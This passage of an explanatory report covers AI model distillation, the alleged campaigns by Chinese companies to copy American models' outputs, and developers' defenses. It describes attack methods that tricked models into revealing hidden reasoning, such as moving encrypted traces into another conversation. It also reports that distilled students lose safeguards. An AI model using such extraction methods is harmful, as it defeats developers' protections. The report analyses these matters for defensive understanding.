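| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after fine-tuning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Exact traces generally helped after fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning they helped only at the largest budget. With about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on visible content scored 18.0 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 13.6 percent for the student trained on exact traces. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* also reports that exact traces led only at the maximum budget. Asianet Newsable's wire story *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the advantage persisted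 "at higher inference budgets", which makes it sound broader than it was.

OpenAI concludes that protecting its reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. The figures support this for users who can afford a lot of computing, but they also show that a student can improve substantially without the traces. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning raised the score of the student trained on visible content from 1.5 to 30.6 percent, more than twice what the student trained on exact traces scored before reinforcement learning. A company that can't get the traces may be able to make up much of the difference with more training of its own.

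The experiment was internal, and nobody outside OpenAI has replicated it. It used one pre-trained student, and OpenAI says it will test other students and training procedures. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in concluding that customers shouldn't see its models' reasoning, though its reporting of an unfavorable result at small budgets is some evidence of candor. Because both students learned from the same teacher, the comparison measures what exact traces add to visible outputs, not what distillation as a whole adds to a student that has never seen the teacher's work.

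### Why distill first and reinforce afterward

Reinforcement learning greatly improved both students, but *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* offers a reason a developer might still need a teacher. It finds that reinforcement learning is better at improving a model's chance of solving a problem on the first attempt, while distillation is the more efficient way to increase the difficulty of the problems the model can solve given several attempts.

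Reinforcement learning rewards approaches that already work some of the time, so the model concentrates on those. If the model never solves a problem, there is nothing to reward. Training on a teacher's text instead penalizes the student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher wrote, so the student picks up a range of approaches, including some it would never have tried.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

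1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

If distillation raises the student's chance of solving a problem from zero to 5 percent per attempt, the student will still usually fail a test that allows one try. But in 20 attempts it has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and reinforcement learning can then build on that success.

This might help explain OpenAI's results. A student model that has learned more approaches could waste a small budget exploring them and benefit from a large one. But a large budget for one answer isn't the same as several separate attempts, and OpenAI's scores alone can't show whether this happened.

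### Whether a student can overtake its teacher

A student can outperform its teacher on some tasks. If a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 60 percent of the time and the company keeps only the correct solutions, the student never trains on the teacher's mistakes. With four independent attempts per problem, the teacher would get at least one right about 97 percent of the time, so filtering would remove very few problems. A student that learned those solutions well could solve more than 60 percent of such problems in a single attempt.

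This works only for problems that the teacher can sometimes solve and whose solutions the company can check. If the teacher always fails, sampling more answers won't produce a correct solution to copy. The company then needs another teacher, human experts, or reinforcement learning that improves the student beyond the teacher's level.

Specialization also helps. Lu notes that smaller models with stronger training often outperform larger, general ones in the field they trained for. A company that wants only a good programming model can spend its whole budget on programming prompts, but the student is unlikely to match the teacher on subjects those prompts don't cover.

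Overtaking a frontier model in every area is much harder. The student's pre-training limits its knowledge, and a few million answers are tiny beside the text used to pre-train a frontier model. Computing is another obstacle. Fine-tuning can take very little, as *s1* demonstrated, but reinforcement learning requires the student to attempt huge numbers of problems. Running the student afterward also takes computing. In OpenAI's experiment, exact traces helped only with a budget of about half a million tokens.

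Released models' benchmark scores are weaker evidence than controlled experiments. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes that test AI. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, averaged 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, against 76.2 percent for the leading American models. It gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20. The article's headline suggests that distillation may explain the gap, and American companies have accused Moonshot of unauthorized distillation. But less computing, weaker pre-training or less work on cybersecurity could equally explain it. Determining how much of the gap came from distillation would require knowing what Moonshot trained the model on.

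### The safeguards a student inherits

A student model learns the teacher's refusals only if the customer collects them and trains the student on them. A company that wants a model with programming skills has little reason to do this. The student also gets none of the teacher's classifiers.

The teacher's developer also can't rely on the model's refusals to keep students from learning dangerous skills. OpenAI trained its students on ordinary programming and defensive work, then tested them for skills that an attacker could use. OpenAI argues that a student can learn from many harmless outputs what the teacher would have refused to help with directly. That is plausible, since repairing a software flaw requires understanding it. The tests measured what the students could do, but not how readily they would help with an attack if asked.

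An open-weight student may already refuse some requests before distillation, and some of those refusals may survive it. But even harmless training data can weaken them, so a company that wants a safe student has to test it again afterward.

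## What is known about large-scale distillation of American models

Accusing a company of distilling a rival's model involves four claims: that someone sent the model many requests, that this person worked for the accused company, that the company trained on the answers, and that the training improved its own model. The rival can see the requests in its logs but usually has to infer the rest. Most of the public evidence comes from American companies and the US government, which have published totals and conclusions but not the logs.

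### DeepSeek and the first suspicions

The accusations became prominent when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Within days, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but published none. The American law and policy journal Just Security reports that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had observed suspicious activity in 2024, and that President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks spoke of "substantial evidence". OpenAI later told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically.

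OpenAI and Microsoft could observe unusual traffic, so their suspicions deserve some weight. Sacks's remark added no verifiable facts. None of this showed how much of R1's ability came from OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, in material accompanying a paper in *Nature*, that it had not deliberately included output from OpenAI's models in its pre-training data. It said, however, that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers generated by those models. A company can therefore train on a rival's outputs without querying the rival's model.

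### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic published the first large numbers in February 2026, when it alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's answer) with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, less than 1 percent of the total, to DeepSeek, which had been under suspicion for a year.

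Anthropic said it had linked the campaigns to the companies through network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and data in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic switched to it within 24 hours. These details make it unlikely that Anthropic was entirely wrong about who was responsible, but outsiders can't check them.

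Many readers were more amused than alarmed. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that commentators recalled Anthropic's own troubles over training data, including the $1.5 billion it had agreed to pay authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Those troubles may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but they don't help establish whether the campaigns happened. A better reason for caution is that Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. It also already supported restricting chip exports to China, and it argued in the same post that the campaigns strengthened the case for doing so.

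In June Anthropic accused Alibaba too. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a Reuters report carried by Euronext, describes a letter in which Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The numbers then grew much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese companies of distillation and gives totals for five of them.

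| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main uses, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collecting reasoning traces to train its Qwen models; help with its own AI research |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Answering customers of its Kimi models; collecting reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Answering some of its customers; collecting reasoning traces |
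| Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Mostly cleaning up text it had already collected |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Reworking its own users' conversations into training data |

The Alibaba total overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding them would double-count. The periods also differ too much to rank the companies from the table.

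Not every exchange is a training example, either. Anthropic claims that Moonshot secretly passed customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. Moonshot could have trained on those answers only if it kept them, and Anthropic says it kept "at least a portion". Most of Zhipu's exchanges produced cleaner versions of traces it already had.

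The counts can also be too low, because they leave out activity Anthropic didn't detect and any data the companies bought from others. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. It also says MiniMax set up a reseller of American models through a shell company, and infers from the reseller's unusual range of products that it was meant to collect conversations. That inference is plausible but weaker than the claims about traffic, because a company could also resell access to make money.

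Attribution is harder when companies share resellers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba was using also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it had to work out which company had sent each request. Anthropic says it attributed all these campaigns with high confidence.

In some of these cases, Anthropic had better evidence of training than those who made accusations in 2025 seem to have had. It says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to monitor training runs, and that Zhipu used Claude to score and filter training data. If that is right, the requests would have shown a good deal about what the companies were doing with the answers.

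### Kimi K3 and the order of events

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released six days earlier. In April, he had sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly Chinese actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* quotes him as saying in July that Moonshot had built a sophisticated internal platform for distilling American models. An API provider can't normally see a customer's internal systems, so the government may have had evidence of its own.

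*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts called the accusations political or reckless and complained that the government had not justified them. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, said that Fable became public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, and joked that his company must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days.

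Xian's joke is a good reply to anyone who thinks K3 is a copy of Fable, because two weeks is far too short to pre-train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. But Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers at the very end of post-training. Fine-tuning can be quick, as *s1* showed with a much smaller model, and MiniMax allegedly redirected its campaign to a new Claude model within a day. Moonshot would have had to collect the data, train on it and test the result in about two weeks, which seems possible for a modest improvement but not for most of K3's ability.

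Anthropic's September report gives little support to the claim that Moonshot built K3 on Fable. It describes the campaigns as targeting Opus, a less capable line of Claude models, and says that most of the requests Moonshot relayed in the ten-day period went to Opus. Only one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models. Anthropic doesn't identify that case, but the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which eventually gave up. Anthropic may know more than it published, but the public evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is considerably stronger than the evidence that it built K3 on Fable.

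Moonshot gave its most detailed denial the day before Kratsios's post. Huang Zhenxin, the head of its enterprise business, told reporters that K3's improvement came mainly from original architecture and that the model was not a distilled copy of an existing one. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang credited, among other things, a new optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. He claimed it could make 20 trillion tokens of training data as effective as 40 trillion. The article also says that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, criticized K3's release but conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

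Huang was answering a rumor that K3 was simply a distilled model. A model can have an original architecture and still learn from Claude's answers in post-training, so his denial and a narrower version of the accusation could both be true.

*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on September 30 OpenAI accused people connected with Moonshot of distilling its models. According to OpenAI's post, as reported by the Indian newspaper The Tribune, a coordinated campaign to obtain hidden reasoning began at a low volume on July 1. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 relevant requests from more than 4,000 users. It then found related activity across more than 15,000 users, and says it had stopped all of it by July 28.

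OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to one group, and it attributed only a core cluster to "individuals associated with Moonshot AI". This attribution doesn't establish that Moonshot ordered the activity or that its employees sent most of the requests.

Business Today raises the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to help train K3. The spike came eight days after K3's release, so those requests can't have contributed to the launched model. The requests from earlier in July could have, but OpenAI described their volume as low. The spike was more likely an attempt to gather material for a later model or to test whether the method worked.

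### The joint advisory

The FBI, the NSA (which gathers foreign intelligence) and CISA (which helps to protect American computer networks) made the broadest accusation in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' AI development strategy.

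The agencies' advisory doesn't establish that distillation was the core, because it doesn't compare distillation with everything else the companies did. The agencies cite the size and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company could run a huge distillation campaign and still owe most of its model's ability to its own pre-training, data and engineering.

The advisory's account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3, the general-purpose model underlying R1. Several of the twelve did not exist when DeepSeek released either model. DeepSeek later released updated versions under similar names, so the table shows which of the twelve were out by each release.

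| DeepSeek release | Date | Listed American models newly available by then |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| R1 | January 2025 | None |
| Updated V3 | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| Updated R1 | May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

(The table omits two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", because OpenAI has not released models under exactly those names. They may be the small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.)

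Later versions explain part of the list. DeepSeek could have used Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews for the May 2025 update of R1, and GPT-5 for some later member of the V3 family. But GPT-5 came out in August, after the last R1 update, so DeepSeek can't have used it to train any version of R1 in the table. GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period the agencies give, which ends in mid-2025. And the agencies describe R1 as "released in early 2025", which suggests they meant the original.

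The agencies probably merged information about several DeepSeek models and gave the wrong dates. If so, DeepSeek may well have distilled all the models on the list at some point, but the list is very weak evidence of how it made the version of R1 that drew worldwide attention in January 2025. The list omits o1, the OpenAI reasoning model to which people most often compared R1.

The agencies name Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a few weeks after M2 came out. The agencies may have meant a later version of M2. They also list gpt-oss-20b as a source for Moonshot, but OpenAI released that model's weights under a permissive license, so training on its answers wasn't obviously unauthorized.

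The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it omits the true cost of the data acquired by distillation. The figure isn't the full cost of developing V3, and DeepSeek said when publishing it that it covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. But buying the outputs would have added little, since a billion tokens of output cost $20,000 at $20 per million. The agencies' point is stronger if they mean what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equally good data without an American model.

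Anthropic's account supports part of the advisory, but the two may not be independent. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the advisory says that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. Anthropic also describes a Z.AI campaign against Opus 4.8 in June. However, Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities, so the agencies may have been repeating its account.

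### Evidence from Chinese documents and the models themselves

Some of the clearest evidence that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models comes from their own papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its November 2026 report, carried by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describes how the practice spread from university experiments into industry.

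In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 examples. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan later used GPT-4o's plans for programming tasks to train a small model to coordinate AI agents.

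In these cases, the developers say what they trained on, so nobody has to infer it from traffic. However, they are far smaller than the alleged campaigns, and the researchers published them openly. These examples make it more plausible that Chinese companies distill American models on a large scale, but they don't confirm Anthropic's numbers or show how companies trained their flagship models.

Reuters found limited evidence that the Chinese government knows about large-scale distillation of American models. Official documents encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but do not direct companies to distill American models. One person told Reuters that developers had recently asked China's industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organized collection of their outputs for training begins. That suggests the regulator knows about the issue,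 but not that it approved any particular campaign.

Another kind of evidence is that some models misidentify themselves. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* cites a study led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who tested how readily various Chinese models revealed a foreign origin. Answers from one of Alibaba's models identified it as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3's answers named OpenAI as its creator. The researchers ranked both among the models most likely to have learned from the outputs of other companies' models.

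A model that misidentifies itself as ChatGPT may have been distilled from it, but a model can also learn to do this from chatbot answers that people have posted online, such as those DeepSeek said were in its web data. The foundation also acknowledges that not every instance of distillation was necessarily adversarial. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has claimed that the government found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. Watermarks are statistical patterns that a developer deliberately puts in its model's outputs, and they could be much better evidence than a mistaken name if the government published the tests.

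K3 also sometimes called itself Claude. According to The Insider, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. Anthropic's later allegations complicate this result, because if Moonshot was sending some customers' requests to Claude, some of those answers may really have come from Claude. Testing the published weights on another computer would avoid this problem, but it still wouldn't show whether the behavior came from a deliberate distillation campaign or from text collected on the web.

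In October 2026, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. SCSP took these figures from Anthropic's disclosures in February and June and labels them as allegations that nobody has independently verified, so they are not additional evidence for Anthropic's claims.

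On a chart of combined benchmark scores, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November. Most of the narrowing came before or around the time the agencies say the campaigns began. Earlier, undetected distillation could have contributed. But as SCSP warns, "Convergence does not establish causation", and benchmark scores can't separate the effects of distillation from Chinese engineers' own progress.

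### Standard practice and broken terms

Some of the disagreement is about whether distillation is wrong, rather than whether it took place. The Straits Times reports that American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The Insider says Beijing had earlier called similar complaints from American companies groundless.

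Anthropic, Kratsios and the security agencies all acknowledge that distillation is standard. They complain that companies used false identities to get access and broke the terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. Several of the experts Shen quotes replied that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, so training on it isn't theft of intellectual property. That may be right, but a company can still break a contract or commit fraud to get the output.

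Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, objects to the phrase "distillation attacks". According to a summary of his May 2026 post, the phrase obscures the difference between a training method that every developer uses and the abuse of an API by using false identities and breaking safeguards. Lambert fears that laws written against the abuse will also hurt American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models.

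*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published by Interconnects in February 2026, also questions how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. It describes text generated by models as perhaps the most useful tool researchers have for improving models day to day, but says that much of the work lies in learning how to produce and use it well. On this view, an American model's answers are valuable, but a weak team would make poor use of them.

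A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side offered measurements of distillation's effect.

### The size of 16 million exchanges

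The scale of Anthropic's first accusation is easier to judge in terms of text and money. Suppose that each exchange produced 2,000 tokens of output, that a token takes up about four bytes, and that output costs $20 per million tokens. Then

16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens,

32 billion × 4 bytes = 128 gigabytes, and

32,000 million tokens × $20 per million = $640,000.

The figure of 2,000 tokens per exchange is an assumption. At 500 tokens, the total would be 8 billion tokens and cost $160,000. At 10,000, which is possible for long programming tasks, it would be 160 billion and cost $3.2 million. The calculation also leaves out charges for prompts and any discounts. Still, the outputs would have been cheap for a company that trains large models. At 2,000 tokens per exchange and the same price per token, Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would come to about 302 billion tokens and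 $6 million.

Thirty-two billion tokens could do little to replace pre-training, since they are only 0.16 percent of the 20 trillion tokens that Huang mentioned when describing Moonshot's optimizer. But fine-tuning takes far less data. DeepSeek fine-tuned the small models it distilled from R1 on 800,000 examples, and 16 million exchanges are 20 times as many. A company that selected its prompts well could collect far more than it needed to improve a model's programming ability.

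The totals also combine very different amounts from each company. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 300 million tokens, worth about $6,000. That was enough for a useful set of fine-tuning examples or for testing an idea, but it is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's overall success. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have mattered much more. The 16,000 requests that OpenAI counted on July 24 and 25 would have produced 32 million tokens, worth $640, though hidden reasoning may be more valuable per token than ordinary answers.

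Neither the volume of requests nor a complete record of them would show how much the answers affected the student model, because the company may discard most of what it collects. Measuring the effect would require training the accused company's model twice, with and without the American outputs, and comparing the results. The company could do this, but its accusers don't have the base model or the rest of the training data.

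American AI companies can run distillation experiments with their own models. Anthropic says that in its research, distillation produced significant gains in programming and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. But its September report doesn't identify the student model or give the number of exchanges used or the size of the gains. OpenAI described its experiment in more detail but didn't include a student trained without the teacher for comparison.

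If Chinese developers lost access to American models, that would provide another test. Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnect, predicts that it would set some of them back temporarily, the independent ones most. He thinks others don't need distillation at all. If the US official's view is right, the gap should widen and stay wide. To tell which happened, observers would need to know that American companies had closed off access and had not just stopped detecting the requests.

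## What can be done to protect outputs

A developer can keep its weights in one building, but it has to send outputs to customers to sell its service. Egress limits would make a stolen weights file take months to transfer out, but they let ordinary answers through. To protect outputs, a developer has to distinguish customers who want answers from those who want training data, though both may ask the same question and pay the same price.

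### Finding the copier among the customers

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced an identity check for organizations using its API. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* (2025), the check required a government ID from a supported country, and one ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. This is a small nuisance for most honest customers. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the check a "baby step" and pointed out that criminals can hijack the credentials of people who have already passed it.

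Limits on each account don't catch much either, because copiers spread their requests across many accounts. The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 averaged about 670 exchanges per account. The accounts it later linked to Alibaba averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer might exceed in a morning, and the users behind OpenAI's July spike sent fewer than four suspicious requests each.

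Developers therefore look for accounts that act together. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French report on the defenses Anthropic described in October 2026, explains that similar wording, payment methods and timing can reveal a campaign even if each request looks normal. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to find people who score its models' responses, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*. But a company testing its own customer-service chatbot also scores responses, so reviewers have to guess why a user is doing it.

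Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands, some of them less than two hours after a campaign began. The speed is more encouraging than the totals, because copiers can open new accounts and a large number of bans may only mean that many people are trying.

Many requests also arrive through other companies. The agencies say that some resellers automatically hide customers' details, and that copiers use software that switches routes when a provider blocks one. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI worked with outside providers to disrupt such accounts and wants its partners' services to have the same protections as its own. OpenAI also shared its findings with the Frontier Model Forum and the government. This should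 help because a network that one developer bans can move to another.

None of these measures stops a copier from buying conversations that other people have already had with a model, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes such purchases as harder to stop than direct attacks.

### Keeping the reasoning hidden

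If a developer can't reliably identify copiers, it can give every customer less to copy. The leading developers already hide reasoning traces, but customers' software often holds the traces in encrypted form between messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the people behind the July campaign manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking this encryption or getting into a database. One method was to move encrypted reasoning into a different conversation and ask the model there to reveal it.

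Independent researchers found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. After the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks.

Anthropic now checks that a trace comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they don't match, the customer gets an error, or can choose to have the model continue without the trace. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on several other models it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts. On some models, a trace also works only for the account that created it or a linked one, which makes it harder for a banned copier to move traces to a new account.

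This also burdens honest developers. Many programs edit earlier messages to shorten a long conversation or change the available tools, and developers may have to rewrite those programs. Dropping the traces instead can significantly increase the amount of output the customer pays for.

Hiding a model's reasoning also makes the model harder for customers to supervise. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that reasoning may be a richer signal of unauthorized behavior than a model's actions and final outputs alone. Customers who let an AI agent work on their computers might want to see that reasoning, but they get only a summary.

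In November 2026 OpenAI reported that it had become much better at protecting traces. Six attacker models tried to recover reasoning, adapting their methods to the system's responses. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. The last two columns assume that each attempt has the same independent chance of success.

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | Success before | Success after | Attempts per success before | Attempts per success after |
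|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | About 2 | 500 |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | About 4 | About 111 |

Five hundred attempts per trace would be expensive and would give OpenAI many chances to notice. But the figures are averages from OpenAI's own tests, and a copier who found one method that worked unusually well would keep using it. The figures also measure only the recovery of hidden reasoning, not how much a student model can learn from the answers, summaries and tool use that customers still receive. In OpenAI's experiment, a student trained only on this visible material improved substantially.

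### Anthropic's drop of up to 99 percent

A month before OpenAI published its figures, Anthropic said that the number of reasoning tokens copiers extracted from Claude was "10 to 100 times lower" than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* attributes the drop to limits on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts, and bans, usage caps and charges for persistent abusers.

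The drop is Anthropic's own measurement, and the company could presumably count only the extraction it detected. If some copiers had switched to a method it didn't recognize, its count would also have fallen. Anthropic says it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attack on the new system, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the company doesn't know how long the defenses will hold.

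Even a real drop of 99 percent could leave a copier with a useful number of traces. If all 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba had been successful attempts to collect traces, one percent of them would be about 1.5 million traces, nearly twice the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its small R1 students. This comparison is rough because Anthropic counts tokens, not exchanges. A company training a much larger model might need more, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that a student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier can get. The defenses probably make distillation slower and less thorough, but not necessarily impractical.

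Anthropic says its false positive rate is below 0.1 percent. The number of honest requests blocked for each attack stopped depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a classifier catches 95 percent of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of honest requests. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, then in a million requests it would stop 95 attacks and block about 1,000 honest requests, more than ten for each attack stopped. If one request in 100 were an attack, it would stop 9,500 attacks and block 990 honest requests. Running the classifier only where attacks are common would therefore avoid blocking many honest customers.

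Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block before the model answers. This makes it expensive to keep probing the filters, but customers whose legitimate requests are blocked by mistake may also have to pay, even though they get no answer.

The company has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At the price assumed earlier for outputs, $20 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $20 million.

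### What summaries still give away

Most tests of these defenses measure a student model's ability immediately after it is trained on the protected outputs, although a real copier would probably go on to use reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) added that step.

Researchers used a weak, freely available model to turn reasoning summaries and final answers into approximate reasoning traces, then trained student models on the results. The reconstructions only had to be about as useful for training as the hidden reasoning, not match it. After reinforcement learning, the reconstructions improved the students about as much as full traces did. The tests included outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and the three companies approved publication of the results.

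Differences in method may explain why this seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that exact traces still helped after reinforcement learning at the largest budget. OpenAI trained its other student on the summaries as they were, while Javaheri and colleagues first expanded them. OpenAI also tested its students on cybersecurity, while Javaheri and colleagues tested theirs, which had no more than 3 billion parameters, on mathematics. It is still unknown whether reconstructed traces would work as well for a frontier-sized student.

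A developer could make reconstruction harder by leaving more out of its model's answers. But Javaheri and colleagues point out that a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as someone collecting proofs to train a model. They suggest that defenses that examine many requests together may work better than changes to individual answers.

### Spoiling the training data

More aggressively, the joint advisory recommends that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. If this worked, the copier would waste time and money training on bad data without knowing why the student model performed poorly.

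Subtly degrading outputs is worse than a ban for an innocent customer, who would notice a ban and could complain. A programmer might unknowingly put degraded code into a product. The copiers may notice the degradation anyway, since the agencies say the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of what they collect.

Researchers have looked for changes that would harm a student without harming the reader. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposed adjusting the probabilities with which the teacher chooses each token. In simplified form, the adjusted weight of a token is

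weight = *p* × exp(*λd*),

where *p* is the token's ordinary probability, *d* estimates how much training on that token would harm a student, and *λ* sets the strength of the defense. The developer estimates *d* with a substitute student, because it doesn't have the copier's model.

For example, suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two ways of continuing a solution. If *λd* is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, the weights are 0.6 and about 1.09, so the second continuation's probability rises from 40 to about 64 percent. Both continuations were already plausible, so the text may still make sense. Thousands of such choices are meant to add up to poor training data.

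This method can visibly damage a model's output. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found cases where a model using it switched languages mid-reasoning, though the question was in English. The final answer could still be correct, so a test that scored only answers would miss the problem. The method also needs extra computing because the substitute student has to run while the teacher generates text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes altering only a few influential parts of a trace to make the changes harder to detect.

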